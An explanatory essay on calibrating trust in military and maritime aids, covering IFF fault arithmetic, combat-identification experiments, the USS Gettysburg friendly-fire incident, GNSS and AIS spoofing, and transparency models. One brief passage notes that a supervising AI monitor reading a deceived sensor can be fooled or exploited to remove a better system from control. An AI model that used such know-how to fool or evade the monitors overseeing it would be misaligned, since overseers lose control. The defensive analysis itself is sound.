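An undetected fault can change what a missing IFF reply means, even though the operator's screen looks the same. Suppose 80 of 100 aircraft approaching a ship are friendly, and hostile aircraft never reply to an IFF signal. When the equipment works normally, 5% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, so 24 aircraft don't reply in total, and 20 of them (83%) are hostile. If a fault in the ship's receiver raises the failure rate to 50%, 60 aircraft don't reply, and 20 of them (33%) are hostile.

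| | Friendly and silent | Hostile and silent | Chance that a silent aircraft is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal equipment | 80 × 5% = 4 | 20 | 4/24 = 17% |
| Faulty equipment | 80 × 50% = 40 | 20 | 40/60 = 67% |

This is Bayes' rule, which in symbols reads

P(friendly | silent) = P(silent | friendly) × P(friendly) / P(silent).

The operator sees a contact without a reply whether or not the equipment has the fault. The contact is probably an enemy if the equipment is working normally, and probably a friend if it has the fault. Friend and enemy are equally likely when friendly aircraft fail to reply 25% of the time. A contact that does reply is a friend in both cases, because only friends send replies.

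Even with normal equipment, a ship that fired at every aircraft that didn't reply would hit a friend about one time in six, so a missing reply is never enough on its own to justify firing. Armed forces combine IFF with flight paths, radar, datalinks and voice calls. The fault affects that process too, because officers who give the missing reply too much weight will accept weaker evidence from the other sources than they should.

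If an operator suspects a fault and puts its probability at 10%, the expected rate at which friends fail to reply is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, which is between the rates for a working and a faulty receiver. A silent aircraft then has a 28% chance of being friendly.

Checking aircraft that the crew already knows to be friendly is a better test for the fault than counting silent contacts. The fault raises the share of silent contacts from 24% to 60%, but a real attack also produces many of them, and a crew that explained them all as an IFF fault would be in serious danger. A friendly aircraft fails to reply 5% of the time in normal operation and 50% of the time under the fault, so one failure multiplies the odds of a fault by ten. If the crew initially puts the probability of a fault at 10%, one silent friendly aircraft raises it to 53%, and a second raises it to 92%. The second figure assumes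 that the two aircraft don't share a problem of their own, such as the wrong code for the day.

A machine could run this check automatically and warn the crew. It would need a list of aircraft known to be friendly, which might have to come from a flight schedule, a datalink or a person.

### Experiments with combat-identification aids

People often use such aids badly when left to themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, while others had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse (27% on average) was more common than disuse (13%) at every level of reliability.

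Misuse can have a higher rate than disuse and still cause fewer mistakes. Suppose the 27% misuse rate applies to an aid's wrong recommendations, the 13% disuse rate applies to its right ones, and neither rate changes with the aid's reliability. An aid that is right 90% of the time is wrong on about 23 of the 226 slides, so misuse would cause about 6 mistakes and disuse about 26. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, misuse would cause about 24 and disuse about 18. Warning people against over-reliance would help users of the less reliable aid but might hurt users of the more reliable one, so a useful warning has to include how reliable the aid is.

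Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested that idea in an experiment. *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of a Canadian defence research project (Bryant, 2009), describes the equipment they simulated. A device on a soldier's rifle sends out a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with IFF, a reply means a friend but the lack of one proves little, so the aid then reports only "unknown".

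The experimenters told half of the participants how reliable the "unknown" response was and left the other half to work it out. They then used signal detection analysis on the shots to measure separately how well each person told enemies from friends and how ready the person was to shoot. They could also calculate how ready a person should be to shoot, based on the proportion of enemies and how serious each kind of mistake was. Someone who shot at "unknown" figures more readily than this optimum was relying on the aid too much.

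In the IFF example, the odds that a silent aircraft is friendly are 1 to 5 with normal equipment and 2 to 1 with the fault. If firing on a friendly aircraft is as bad as failing to fire on a hostile one, an operator who has the fault should demand ten times as much other evidence of hostility before firing.

Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability for themselves, and those who learned the true figure trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately. Participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability correlated with their trust in it, and trust correlated with reliance, but belief and reliance were not closely linked. Bryant takes this to mean that belief affects reliance through trust, as Lee and See's account of trust as an attitude would suggest. In a second experiment in the project, changing how soldiers switched the aid on and what form its response took altered their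 trust in the aid but generally not their reliance on it.

In work published in 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways to display the reliability figure. They compared a pie chart with a mesh, a pattern that breaks up and dims as reliability falls. They also compared showing reliability and identification in one symbol with showing them separately. According to Bryant's summary, the mesh made people better at telling friends from enemies, and the single symbol led to more appropriate reliance. The single symbol's advantage may be larger in the field than on a desktop computer, because a soldier with a rifle raised would find it hard to check a separate gauge.

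All of this took place on screens, with little at stake. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a live-fire study that came closer to combat. Twelve military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification aid while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. The aid was right either 100% or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot. Neither significantly affected how many threats they missed, and using the aid did not slow them down meaningfully. With only twelve soldiers, the study could have missed smaller effects. The results suggest that an unreliable aid mainly endangers one's own side, but the study didn't test whether telling soldiers about the unreliability would have helped.

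### Why some disclosures did not help

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) discusses two other studies in which researchers told people how reliable an aid was and found no benefit. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) had participants track a target, manage fuel and supervise an automated monitor at once. They told participants that the monitor caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults. These participants did no better than those in an earlier study who had no such information. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) drew rings on simulated sonar returns to show how likely each was to be a real target. The rings did not seem to make people better at telling targets from noise.

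Du and colleagues suspected that the kind of number made the difference. They tested 60 people on a simulated surveillance task. Each person used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred and could switch to a second display with four drone images, one of which might contain a threat. A detector sounded an alert when it registered a threat. They used a less reliable detector for 50 trials and a more reliable one for another 50, and gave each of three groups a different kind of number.

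| Kind of figure | Meaning | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | How often the detector is right | 74% | 90% |
| Predictive value of an alert | How often an alert means a threat | 54% | 78% |
| Predictive value of silence | How often silence means no threat | 92% | 97% |
| Hit rate | How often a threat sets off an alert | 87% | 93% |
| Correct-rejection rate | How often the detector stays silent when there is no threat | 69% | 89% |

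An operator who sees an alert or silence needs to know how likely it is to be correct. A predictive value is that probability, whereas a hit rate is the probability of an alert when a threat is present. To convert a hit rate into a predictive value, the operator has to know how common threats are and apply Bayes' rule, which most people find difficult. The vehicle sensor described earlier had a hit rate of 90%, but the predictive value of its alarms was only about 16%.

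The figures clearly changed how people responded when the detector was silent. The table gives the share of silent trials in which they neither checked the images nor reported a threat, and their average combined score per trial on the two tasks, out of 15.

| Figures that the group received | Relied on silence, less reliable detector | Relied on silence, more reliable detector | Score, less reliable detector | Score, more reliable detector |
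|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall success | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

The group with hit and correct-rejection rates scored significantly lower than each of the others. The three groups did not differ significantly in their trust ratings or their accuracy in finding threats. People who knew the predictive values scored higher because they spent less time on needless checks and had more time for the joystick. Again, reliance changed without a measurable change in trust. Since every group received some figure, the experiment can't show that disclosure is better than none.

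If nothing distinguishes one silent trial from the next, the best policy is to check all of them or none, depending on the time a check takes and the points it is likely to save. The predictive values therefore can't in general be the ideal rates of reliance, as Du and colleagues assume when they say people should rely on silence 92% of the time if it is right 92% of the time. Here a wrong decision about a threat lost at most 5 points, so accepting silence from the less reliable detector lost at most 5 × 2/26 ≈ 0.4 points per trial on average, while accepting its alerts without looking lost about 5 × 11/24 ≈ 2.3. Each check took at least a second of a ten-second trial, so checking the alerts and ignoring the silence was probably a good plan. The group given predictive values came closest to it, relying on silence 84% of the time and accepting alerts blindly only 18% of the time. Du and colleagues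 attribute many of the checks on alerts to boredom with the joystick, but checking alerts was also reasonable under the scoring rules.

The distinction between kinds of figure explains Bagheri and Jamieson's result, because they disclosed a hit rate. It does not explain the sonar study by Fletcher and colleagues, where the rings showed a predictive value, the probability that a return came from a target. But that study may conflict less than it seems to with the one by Du and colleagues. Fletcher and colleagues looked for an improvement in telling targets from noise, and Du and colleagues found no difference in accuracy either. Their display instead improved how people divided their attention. A likelihood display may help someone who must decide which returns to study, but do little for someone who is already studying every return closely.

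A 2016 experiment by Walliser and colleagues fits that reading. Participants supervised four uncrewed aircraft that labelled targets as friend or enemy, and those who knew how often the labels were right chose a better strategy and performed better. With four aircraft to watch, deciding where to look was presumably a large part of the job.

Du and colleagues note that few studies used a real recognition algorithm. Most experimenters chose a reliability in advance and programmed the aid to match it, so the figure they disclosed was accurate. Most of these experiments therefore show how people use an accurate figure, but not what they do when fog or a fault has made it wrong, a limitation that matters more in combat than in the laboratory.

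Predictive values are the most usable kind of figure, but also among the quickest to become inaccurate. If an attack begins and the share of friendly aircraft in the IFF example falls from 80% to 50%, the chance that a silent aircraft is friendly drops from 17% to 5% with normal equipment and from 67% to 33% with the fault. This happens even though friendly aircraft still fail to reply at the same rates, 5% with normal equipment and 50% with the fault. To show the operator the predictive value, a display would have to combine the state of the equipment, which a machine may be able to measure, with the current mix of aircraft, which people may know better.

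### USS *Gettysburg* and the limits of a health display

Crews still shoot down friendly aircraft, as when Kuwaiti friendly fire destroyed US F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026. According to sources in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026), a surface-to-air missile hit a jet flown by one of the same pilots over Iran about a month later. The report doesn't explain why the Kuwaiti crews fired. Unless investigators establish what those crews saw and whether their equipment was working, the incident can't support any conclusion about identification aids.

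On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, USS *Gettysburg*, an American cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as one of those missiles.

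The Navy's investigation found that several sources of identification had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times reports that the Link 16 datalink went down at about 6 p.m. universal time and came back just after 9. The cruiser fired at 11:25, so that outage alone doesn't explain the mistake. But the investigation also listed an unresolved problem with the Link 16 messages in which friendly aircraft report their own position and identity.

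TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation on several intermittent faults in the IFF equipment. Sometimes the display was stale or did not show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military form of IFF. At other times the system failed to match IFF data with the tracks from a network that combines the radar measurements of several ships and aircraft. Any of these faults could make a friendly aircraft appear not to have replied. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An early-warning aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

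The people on watch did not know that IFF was not working, according to TWZ. Others on the ship had seen it fail often, but reports of the failures had not gone properly up the chain of command. The investigation describes an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew probably read too much into that label. The IFF calculation describes this situation, except that the actual failure rate that night is not public.

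A display of system health could have shown the faults only if the system had detected them. A total loss of signal is easy to detect, but an error in matching data from an IFF receiver and a radar network is much harder to detect when each passes its own tests. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF trouble was an interoperability problem and affected other ships besides *Gettysburg*. Comparing the system's output with aircraft known to be friendly might have exposed the problem. A carrier's returning jets provide many chances to do this, but only if the cruiser knows which aircraft they are.

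Air Force Times reports that *Gettysburg*'s watch also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, so they misjudged the share of contacts that were friendly as well as the IFF failure rate. Suppose they thought that only 5% of approaching contacts could be friendly. The probability that a silent contact was friendly would then be about 0.3% if IFF worked normally, and about 2.6% if half the friendly replies were missing. A perfect display of IFF health would have raised their estimate about tenfold but still left them almost sure that they were looking at a missile. A correct list of the aircraft still in the air would probably have helped more.

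Expecting a threat may have made matters worse. In one of the Canadian experiments that Bryant summarizes, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. When the briefing warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts but did not become significantly better at recognizing real enemies. They also mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies, although that effect was marginal. The cruiser's crew faced a real threat, which arrived sooner than they expected.

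Problems with planning and communication, not just electronics, contributed to the wrong picture of the sky. *Gettysburg* was in charge of the strike group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. The air defence plan went out without full approval and did not reach every unit. When the Houthis responded early, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. The carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information, and some radio messages went unacknowledged.

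The crew also skipped steps that should have prevented the launch. Aboard the cruiser, some people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." After the first report of the engagement, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, by which time it was clear without a sensor display that something was wrong.

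Official accounts differ in how much weight they give to the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people willing to challenge a mistaken decision. It mentions neither IFF nor Link 16. The investigation counts the faulty equipment among the circumstances but still holds the captain responsible, because he could have understood the faults and allowed for them. It calls his decision wrong given all the information available to him. Hawley's objection about Patriot could also be raised against that judgement, since information can exist somewhere on a ship without reaching the captain in time.

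According to TWZ, the Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults and begun 15 training initiatives. Repairing IFF removes a fault that a health display would only have reported, but the next fault may also go undetected. A health display would help with that only if crews took it seriously. On a ship where IFF had been failing for weeks, a warning light might have been on so often that the watch stopped noticing it. To be useful, the warning would have to trigger a required action, such as asking the carrier by voice about every unidentified contact heading towards its deck.

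## Deception by an adversary

The IFF faults aboard *Gettysburg* caused harm because they happened to hide friendly replies on a night when the crew expected missiles. An adversary who falsifies a signal can choose when to do it. If a receiver goes wrong by accident on one flight in a hundred, most of those errors will matter little, but an enemy able to cause the same number of errors will save them for flights near something it wants to hide.

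A deceived machine may continue to report high confidence, because a good forgery produces steady readings that agree with one another. Even a machine whose stated confidence was accurate on the test range can report a false position as nearly certain. The Nautical Institute's *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing* warns mariners that satellite navigation can show dangerously misleading positions without raising any alarm.

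A good record is little protection against a deceptive adversary. If accidents spoiled 1% of flights at random, a run of 300 good flights would occur only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so such a run is decent evidence that the accident rate is below 1%. It is very little evidence about whether an enemy is waiting to interfere with flight 301. In October 2025, after a week with fewer reports of satellite navigation trouble, MSCIO (2025), an EU naval centre that advises merchant ships, told masters not to trust the recent low figures.

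### Sensors, messages and habits

*Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), a survey of civil drones, lists the aircraft, the control station and the human operator as separate targets. For questions of trust, a more useful division is into what the machine senses, what the machine and operator send each other, and what the operator has learned to believe.

Merchant ships show why sensing and sending need separate treatment. They broadcast their positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a ship can come to broadcast a false position. An outsider may deceive its satellite receiver, so that it broadcasts the wrong position without the crew intending it, or the crew may falsify the broadcast while the receiver works correctly. The two cases look the same on another ship's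 screen. Securing the radio message against outsiders would prevent neither, though it would stop an outsider from broadcasting the position of a ship that does not exist.

Attacks that work by changing an operator's habits take longer. An operator who has heard fifty false alarms learns to ignore the alarm, and one who has received hundreds of accurate reports may stop checking them. An enemy can later exploit either habit, and inspecting the machine would not reveal it.

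### Two sensors and one deceiver

Suppose two sensors watch a road that is as likely to be clear as not before they report. Each sensor is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both would report "clear" 81% of the time if the road were clear and 1% of the time if it were not. If both report "clear", the probability that the road is clear is therefore 0.81 / 0.82 = 98.8%.

Now add a 10% chance that an adversary controls both sensors and always makes them show "clear". The probability becomes

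(0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1) / [(0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1)] = 0.829 / 0.938 = 88.4%,

which is lower than the 90% that a single sensor would give if no attack were possible. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the attack, and another sensor open to the same attack does nothing to reduce it.

| What the operator has | Probability that the road is clear |
|---|---|
| Two sensors report "clear", no attack possible | 98.8% |
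| Two report "clear", 10% chance of an attack on both | 88.4% |
| Three report "clear", all open to the same attack | 88.2% |
| Twenty report "clear", all open to the same attack | 67.7% |
| Two open to attack and one beyond its reach, all report "clear" | 98.6% |
| The same three, but the one beyond reach reports "not clear" | 45.8% |

Twenty uncompromised sensors that are each independently wrong one time in ten would all correctly report a clear road only 12% of the time, so unanimous agreement among them is a sign that somebody has interfered. An operator who sees twenty matching green symbols, however, is likely to take them as evidence that the sensors are working properly.

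A sensor that the attack can't reach is useful even when it disagrees. In the last row, the probability of an attack rises from the original 10% to 55%, which is high enough to justify sending someone to look.

The calculation overstates the reliability of the sensors' reports because it assumes the adversary attacks as often when the road is empty as when it is not. If attacks still occur on 10% of occasions, but only when something is on the road, two reports of "clear" are correct only 79.6% of the time. The 10% is also a guess. Under the original assumptions, two "clear" reports are correct 97.6% of the time if the chance of attack is 1%, and an operator seldom has a count of past attacks for choosing between the two rates.

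### Ships and drones led astray

Raymaker and colleagues searched AIS data for spoofing that affects many ships at once. They flagged ships that appeared on land, moved faster than 60 knots or jumped more than five kilometres from where their speed and heading should have put them. Then they looked for places where many ships showed these anomalies at the same time. In data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025, they found 31 areas with persistent anomalies, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. The method can't detect spoofing that shifts ships' reported positions by less than its thresholds.

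One of the places was in the Red Sea off Sudan, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 and stayed stuck for more than five weeks. The data show the same pattern of false positions there in January. Inside GNSS, a trade publication on satellite navigation, reports that several independent analyses attribute the grounding to deliberate interference, but that the shipping company has not publicly confirmed this. If the analyses are right, the earlier spoofing was a useful warning, though its absence would have been only weak evidence that the area was safe.

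Jamming and spoofing may also have sent long-range drones off course. On 25 March 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit the chimney of a power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking that night. Another had exploded in Latvia about an hour earlier, and a third had come down in Lithuania within the previous two days. *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (Military Times, 2026) reports that officials and analysts suspected Russian jamming and spoofing, but that nobody could say whether Russia was steering the drones into NATO countries or only defending its ports. The flights, of up to 1,000 kilometres, were also long enough to magnify small navigation errors.

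On 7 May two more drones entered Latvia and damaged four empty oil tanks. Ukraine's foreign minister then said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them, which Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls the strongest public confirmation so far. The minister spoke for a government whose weapons had just hit a friendly country, and the remarks Höller quotes include no technical evidence. *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that Lithuania's foreign minister made the same accusation. The problem has continued, with at least four stray drones over the Baltic states in one night in November, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026) in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*.

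### How operators respond to a possible attack

These cases show that navigation can be badly wrong, but they don't show what the people in charge believed at the time. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) studied such beliefs directly. Thirty-two US Air Force officers supervised a simulated uncrewed ground vehicle through eight scenarios, with an automated aid, the "Sentinel", that warned them of cyber-attacks. The Sentinel sometimes missed an attack or gave a false warning.

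False warnings did little damage, and 95.3% of the officers' responses in those scenarios were highly desirable. The officers had more trouble with missed attacks. They noticed that something was wrong, grew more suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer and disagreed about what to do. In these scenarios, 17.2% of responses were less desirable and 21.9% counted as over-reliance. A false warning did not raise suspicion by itself. In his dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay suggests that a warning instead prompts people to search more widely, and that suspicion depends on what they find.

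Across the experiment, officers who were more suspicious performed worse. That doesn't prove that suspicion hurt their performance, because a confusing attack would both make officers suspicious and make the right response hard to find. The performance measure also included response time, so officers lost points for pausing to check.

An experiment with sailors points the other way. Kurt, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents*, put 61 certificated seafarers through a simulated passage of the Istanbul Strait with spoofed navigation. Those trained in situational awareness were more suspicious, checked independent sources more often, relied less on the main electronic chart and completed more safe passages. Perhaps the result differs because these sailors could act on their suspicion, since a navigator who doubts the chart can check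 the radar or look out of the window. The results describe crews under attack, so they don't show how much time or attention the same training would take from a crew whose navigation was sound.

Operators can also provide an independent check on a drone's position. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019), participants helped detect spoofed drones by using the camera view to work out where each drone really was. The researchers judged the approach viable. Participants used two main strategies, and neither was significantly better at correct detection.

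Operator checks take time, so someone has to decide when to request them. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (2019) models this decision as a game between a drone, a hidden attacker and an advisory system that schedules the checks. The method treats the operator's attention as limited and calculates bounds on the drone's chance of reaching its target with a limited number of checks. The accuracy of these bounds depends on how well the model describes the attacker.

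*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) records drone operators' decisions before and after they see an explained intrusion alert, because researchers need to know what people thought beforehand to tell whether a display helps them resist a lie. One score covers switches to correct advice, and another covers cases where operators rightly keep their own judgement despite wrong advice. A persuasive explanation could raise the first score and lower the second, and an overall accuracy figure might hide the loss.

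### The cost of suspicion

An operator who learns that a machine may be giving false information may stop using it, which helps the enemy as much as breaking the machine would. Airline pilots have faced a similar problem. OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, citing The Telegraph, reports that 27 flights were spoofed on 1 August 2023, 1,394 on the same date in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. Most were unintentionally affected by military defences against drones.

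False positions disrupt the system that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. A 2024 workgroup report circulated through ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, found that the system does not work properly after spoofing, even when satellite coverage returns, and called the number of false alerts "astounding". According to OpsGroup, an association of people in flight operations, false alerts can come hours after the spoofing, and many crews switch the system off. Coen George of the Dutch pilots' association warns in The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025) that pilots who are used to ignoring false warnings may dismiss a real one.

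Operators can be misled without an adversary. When the ship *Rosco Poplar* nearly grounded on the Great Barrier Reef, its satellite receiver had malfunctioned, and a traffic controller ashore mistook an unusual-looking grounding alert for an error. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* found that, as a result, nobody told the crew in time that they were near the reef.

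The Air Force officers coped with false warnings far better than this suggests, but they saw only a few. How many an operator sees depends on the detector and on how often the enemy attacks. Mobility Engineering's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* describes software that stopped 99% of one kind of attack on messages to a replica of an army ground vehicle and raised false alarms less than 2% of the time. Suppose those rates apply per mission, with false alarms at 2%. If the enemy attacks one mission in a thousand, a thousand missions produce about one real alarm and 20 false ones, so about 5% of alarms are real. If the enemy attacks one mission in ten, about 85% are real.

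Whether an operator is better off dropping the aid after an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be right. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time when nobody interferes and always wrong when an enemy controls it, and the operator alone is right 70% of the time. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is right, the aid is the better choice when 0.9(1 − *p*) > 0.7, or when *p* is below about 22%. If 5% of alarms are right, dropping the aid lowers accuracy from about 86% to 70%. If 85% are right, an operator who keeps the aid is correct about 14% of the time.

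The limit should be lower where a lie could lead to a strike on friendly troops, since the sum treats all mistakes as equally bad. Another difficulty is that the enemy decides how often to attack. An enemy who can set off the alarm without controlling the aid can also push the operator down to 70% at will.

### Authenticated messages

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message. The sender calculates a short code from the message and a secret key, and attaches it. The receiver, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the code is 32 bits long, someone without the key has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of guessing it. A counter or time stamp inside the message prevents anyone from passing off an old order as a new one.

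Message authentication protects orders to the machine and reports to the operator only against forgery in transit. A drone with a spoofed navigation receiver will still send an authenticated report of the wrong position. Similarly, a valid code on an order does not show that the operator who gave it had accurate information about the road.

Authentication is also patchy. Raymaker and colleagues note that civilian GPS signals are typically neither encrypted nor authenticated. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) still lists authentication light enough for consumer drones as a task for future research. Under strict authentication, a machine with the wrong key for the day will reject a genuine order to break off an attack. Designers could require weaker proof for an order to stop than for an order to strike, which would make accidents less deadly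 but also make it easier for the enemy to stop the machine.

### Checks of a different kind

To catch a deceived sensor, the operator needs a source that the same attack can't affect. Admiralty (2025), the British publisher of nautical charts, advises crews to take fixes by hand on buoys and landmarks, whose positions don't depend on satellite signals. It also advises them to lay the radar picture over the electronic chart and to compare the satellite position with one worked out from speed and heading.

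Adding more receivers of the same kind helps much less. The 2026 survey suggests that drones in a swarm could detect spoofing by comparing observations and reaching a consensus. But if a false signal shifts every drone by the same amount, the distances between them stay the same and the comparison reveals no error. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot and bases its defence on absolute anchors, which are references outside the swarm. Raymaker and colleagues could detect the spoofing of ships that were shifted together in their data only because they could compare the tracks with coastlines and with the way ships move.

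It isn't always obvious which sources are independent. Airliners feed satellite data into so many systems that a position display and a terrain warning may both be repeating one false signal. Independent sources tend to be weaker. Landmarks disappear in fog and there are none in mid-ocean, while estimates from speed and heading lose accuracy over time. The deception may also be too slight to notice. According to the 2026 survey, stealthy spoofing can mimic the natural drift of GPS positions and so stay below the threshold at which a monitor would react.

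Samsó Pericón's second AI runs on a separate network, but if it reads the same deceived receiver as the AI it supervises, it will approve the same mistake. Because it can also take over, an enemy who could make correct behaviour look abnormal could use it to remove the better system from control.

### Alerts that name the doubtful input

An alert that says only "possible cyber-attack" leaves the operator to trust all of the system's inputs or none of them. An alert such as "satellite position differs from camera position by two kilometres; compass and speed agree with camera" lets the operator disregard the satellite receiver and keep using the other inputs. This applies the specific trust that Lee and See recommend to the inputs of one machine. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup similarly advises airline crews, where their procedures allow it, to silence forward-looking terrain alerts at cruising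 altitude, where these are false, instead of disregarding all terrain warnings.

When only two sources disagree, though, the alert can't show which is wrong, and a detector that flagged the accurate one would lead the operator to trust the false one. The experiments with officers and sailors don't establish whether people handle a specific alert better than a general one, but it seems likely, since the sailors did well when they had particular things to check.

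### What transparency gives away

Anything a machine shows its operator could also inform an enemy who intercepts its transmissions or captures it. Encryption protects the content of messages, but transmitting can still reveal the sender's location. Capture is harder to guard against. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys write in *Drone Hack* that Iran obtained a CIA surveillance drone in December 2011 with only minor damage. Iran's account of how it came down is disputed, but anyone who holds an intact machine has time to study it.

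A machine built to explain its decisions may be especially informative to an enemy that captures it. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a system works, so they make its security depend only on the key, which the owner can change after a capture. Many deception detectors have no key and depend on thresholds and comparisons. A stored explanation of why the machine rejected one position and accepted another helps the enemy work out which deceptions would succeed. Even an alert without an explanation can help an enemy able to read it, because it shows that the machine has detected the deception.

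The operator needs to know how doubtful the machine's position is more urgently than how the software judged it. The machine could therefore report only its state during the mission, and operators could learn its reasoning in training beforehand. Together with short-lived keys and little data stored on board, this would limit what an adversary could learn from a captured machine. But when engineers change the software's rule to counter a new Russian or Iranian technique, operators trained on the old rule would misread the alerts until someone explained the change.

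## What the machine shows the human

If a drone reported only its state, an enemy could learn less from it, but its operator may also need to know why it chose a route and what result it expects. Without that information, the operator can notice that something has changed and still not know whether to step in. Researchers have built displays that include or omit each kind of information and tested whether people make better decisions when it is included.

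### Raw data, predictability and explanation

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand a machine's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. By that standard, a screen full of accurate numbers may not be transparent. An engineer might be able to work out whether a drone will get home from a heading of 084 degrees, a speed of 20 metres per second and a battery at 14.6 volts, but an operator with three other drones to watch needs the screen to show whether it will. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) reports that indicators summarizing a robot's situation reduced people's mental workload and helped them react faster when they had to change how much the robot did on its own.

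A machine is predictable if the operator can foresee what it will do. This may not require a display, since an operator who knows that a drone will turn back when jammed can expect the turn even while looking at a blank screen. If a drone instead explains each change of route only after making it, the operator understands its past choices but can't anticipate the next one.

Researchers disagree about how transparency relates to explainability. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Delft, uses "transparency" to mean disclosing information and "explainability" to mean clarifying it. "Route changed" is a disclosure, and "route changed because of fog" adds a clarification. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) treats explainable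 AI and automation transparency as the same thing. The Army's model covers both disclosure and clarification but keeps them separate so that designers can include one without the other.

### The three levels of the SAT model

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, called their model Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, or SAT. It sorts what a machine can show into three levels:

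- Level 1 covers what the machine is doing, including its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers why, meaning its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, such as fuel or a no-fly zone.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

The levels come from the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of a changing environment. Endsley divided it into perceiving the elements of the environment, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A ship's officer might see a dot on the radar, understand that it is a vessel on a crossing course, and foresee a collision in ten minutes. Each SAT level supports the corresponding kind of awareness, but only of the machine, so an operator could know everything about a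 drone and still not know that a friendly patrol is on the road below it.

Unlike the kinds of awareness in Endsley's account, the SAT levels don't each have to build on the one before. Chen and colleagues note that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action (level 1) and the likely outcome (level 3), without the reasons (level 2).

They also insist that transparency is meant to calibrate trust, which can mean lowering it. They want operators to accept the machine's advice more often when it is right and reject it more often when it is wrong.

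### A report from a drone without satellite navigation

The drone in the earlier compass example flies at 20 metres per second, and its compass may be wrong by up to two degrees. Suppose it loses satellite navigation 10 kilometres from a supply truck. Five minutes later, it has 4 kilometres to go and the radio link is still good enough for a full report. Its camera covers 200 metres on each side of its path.

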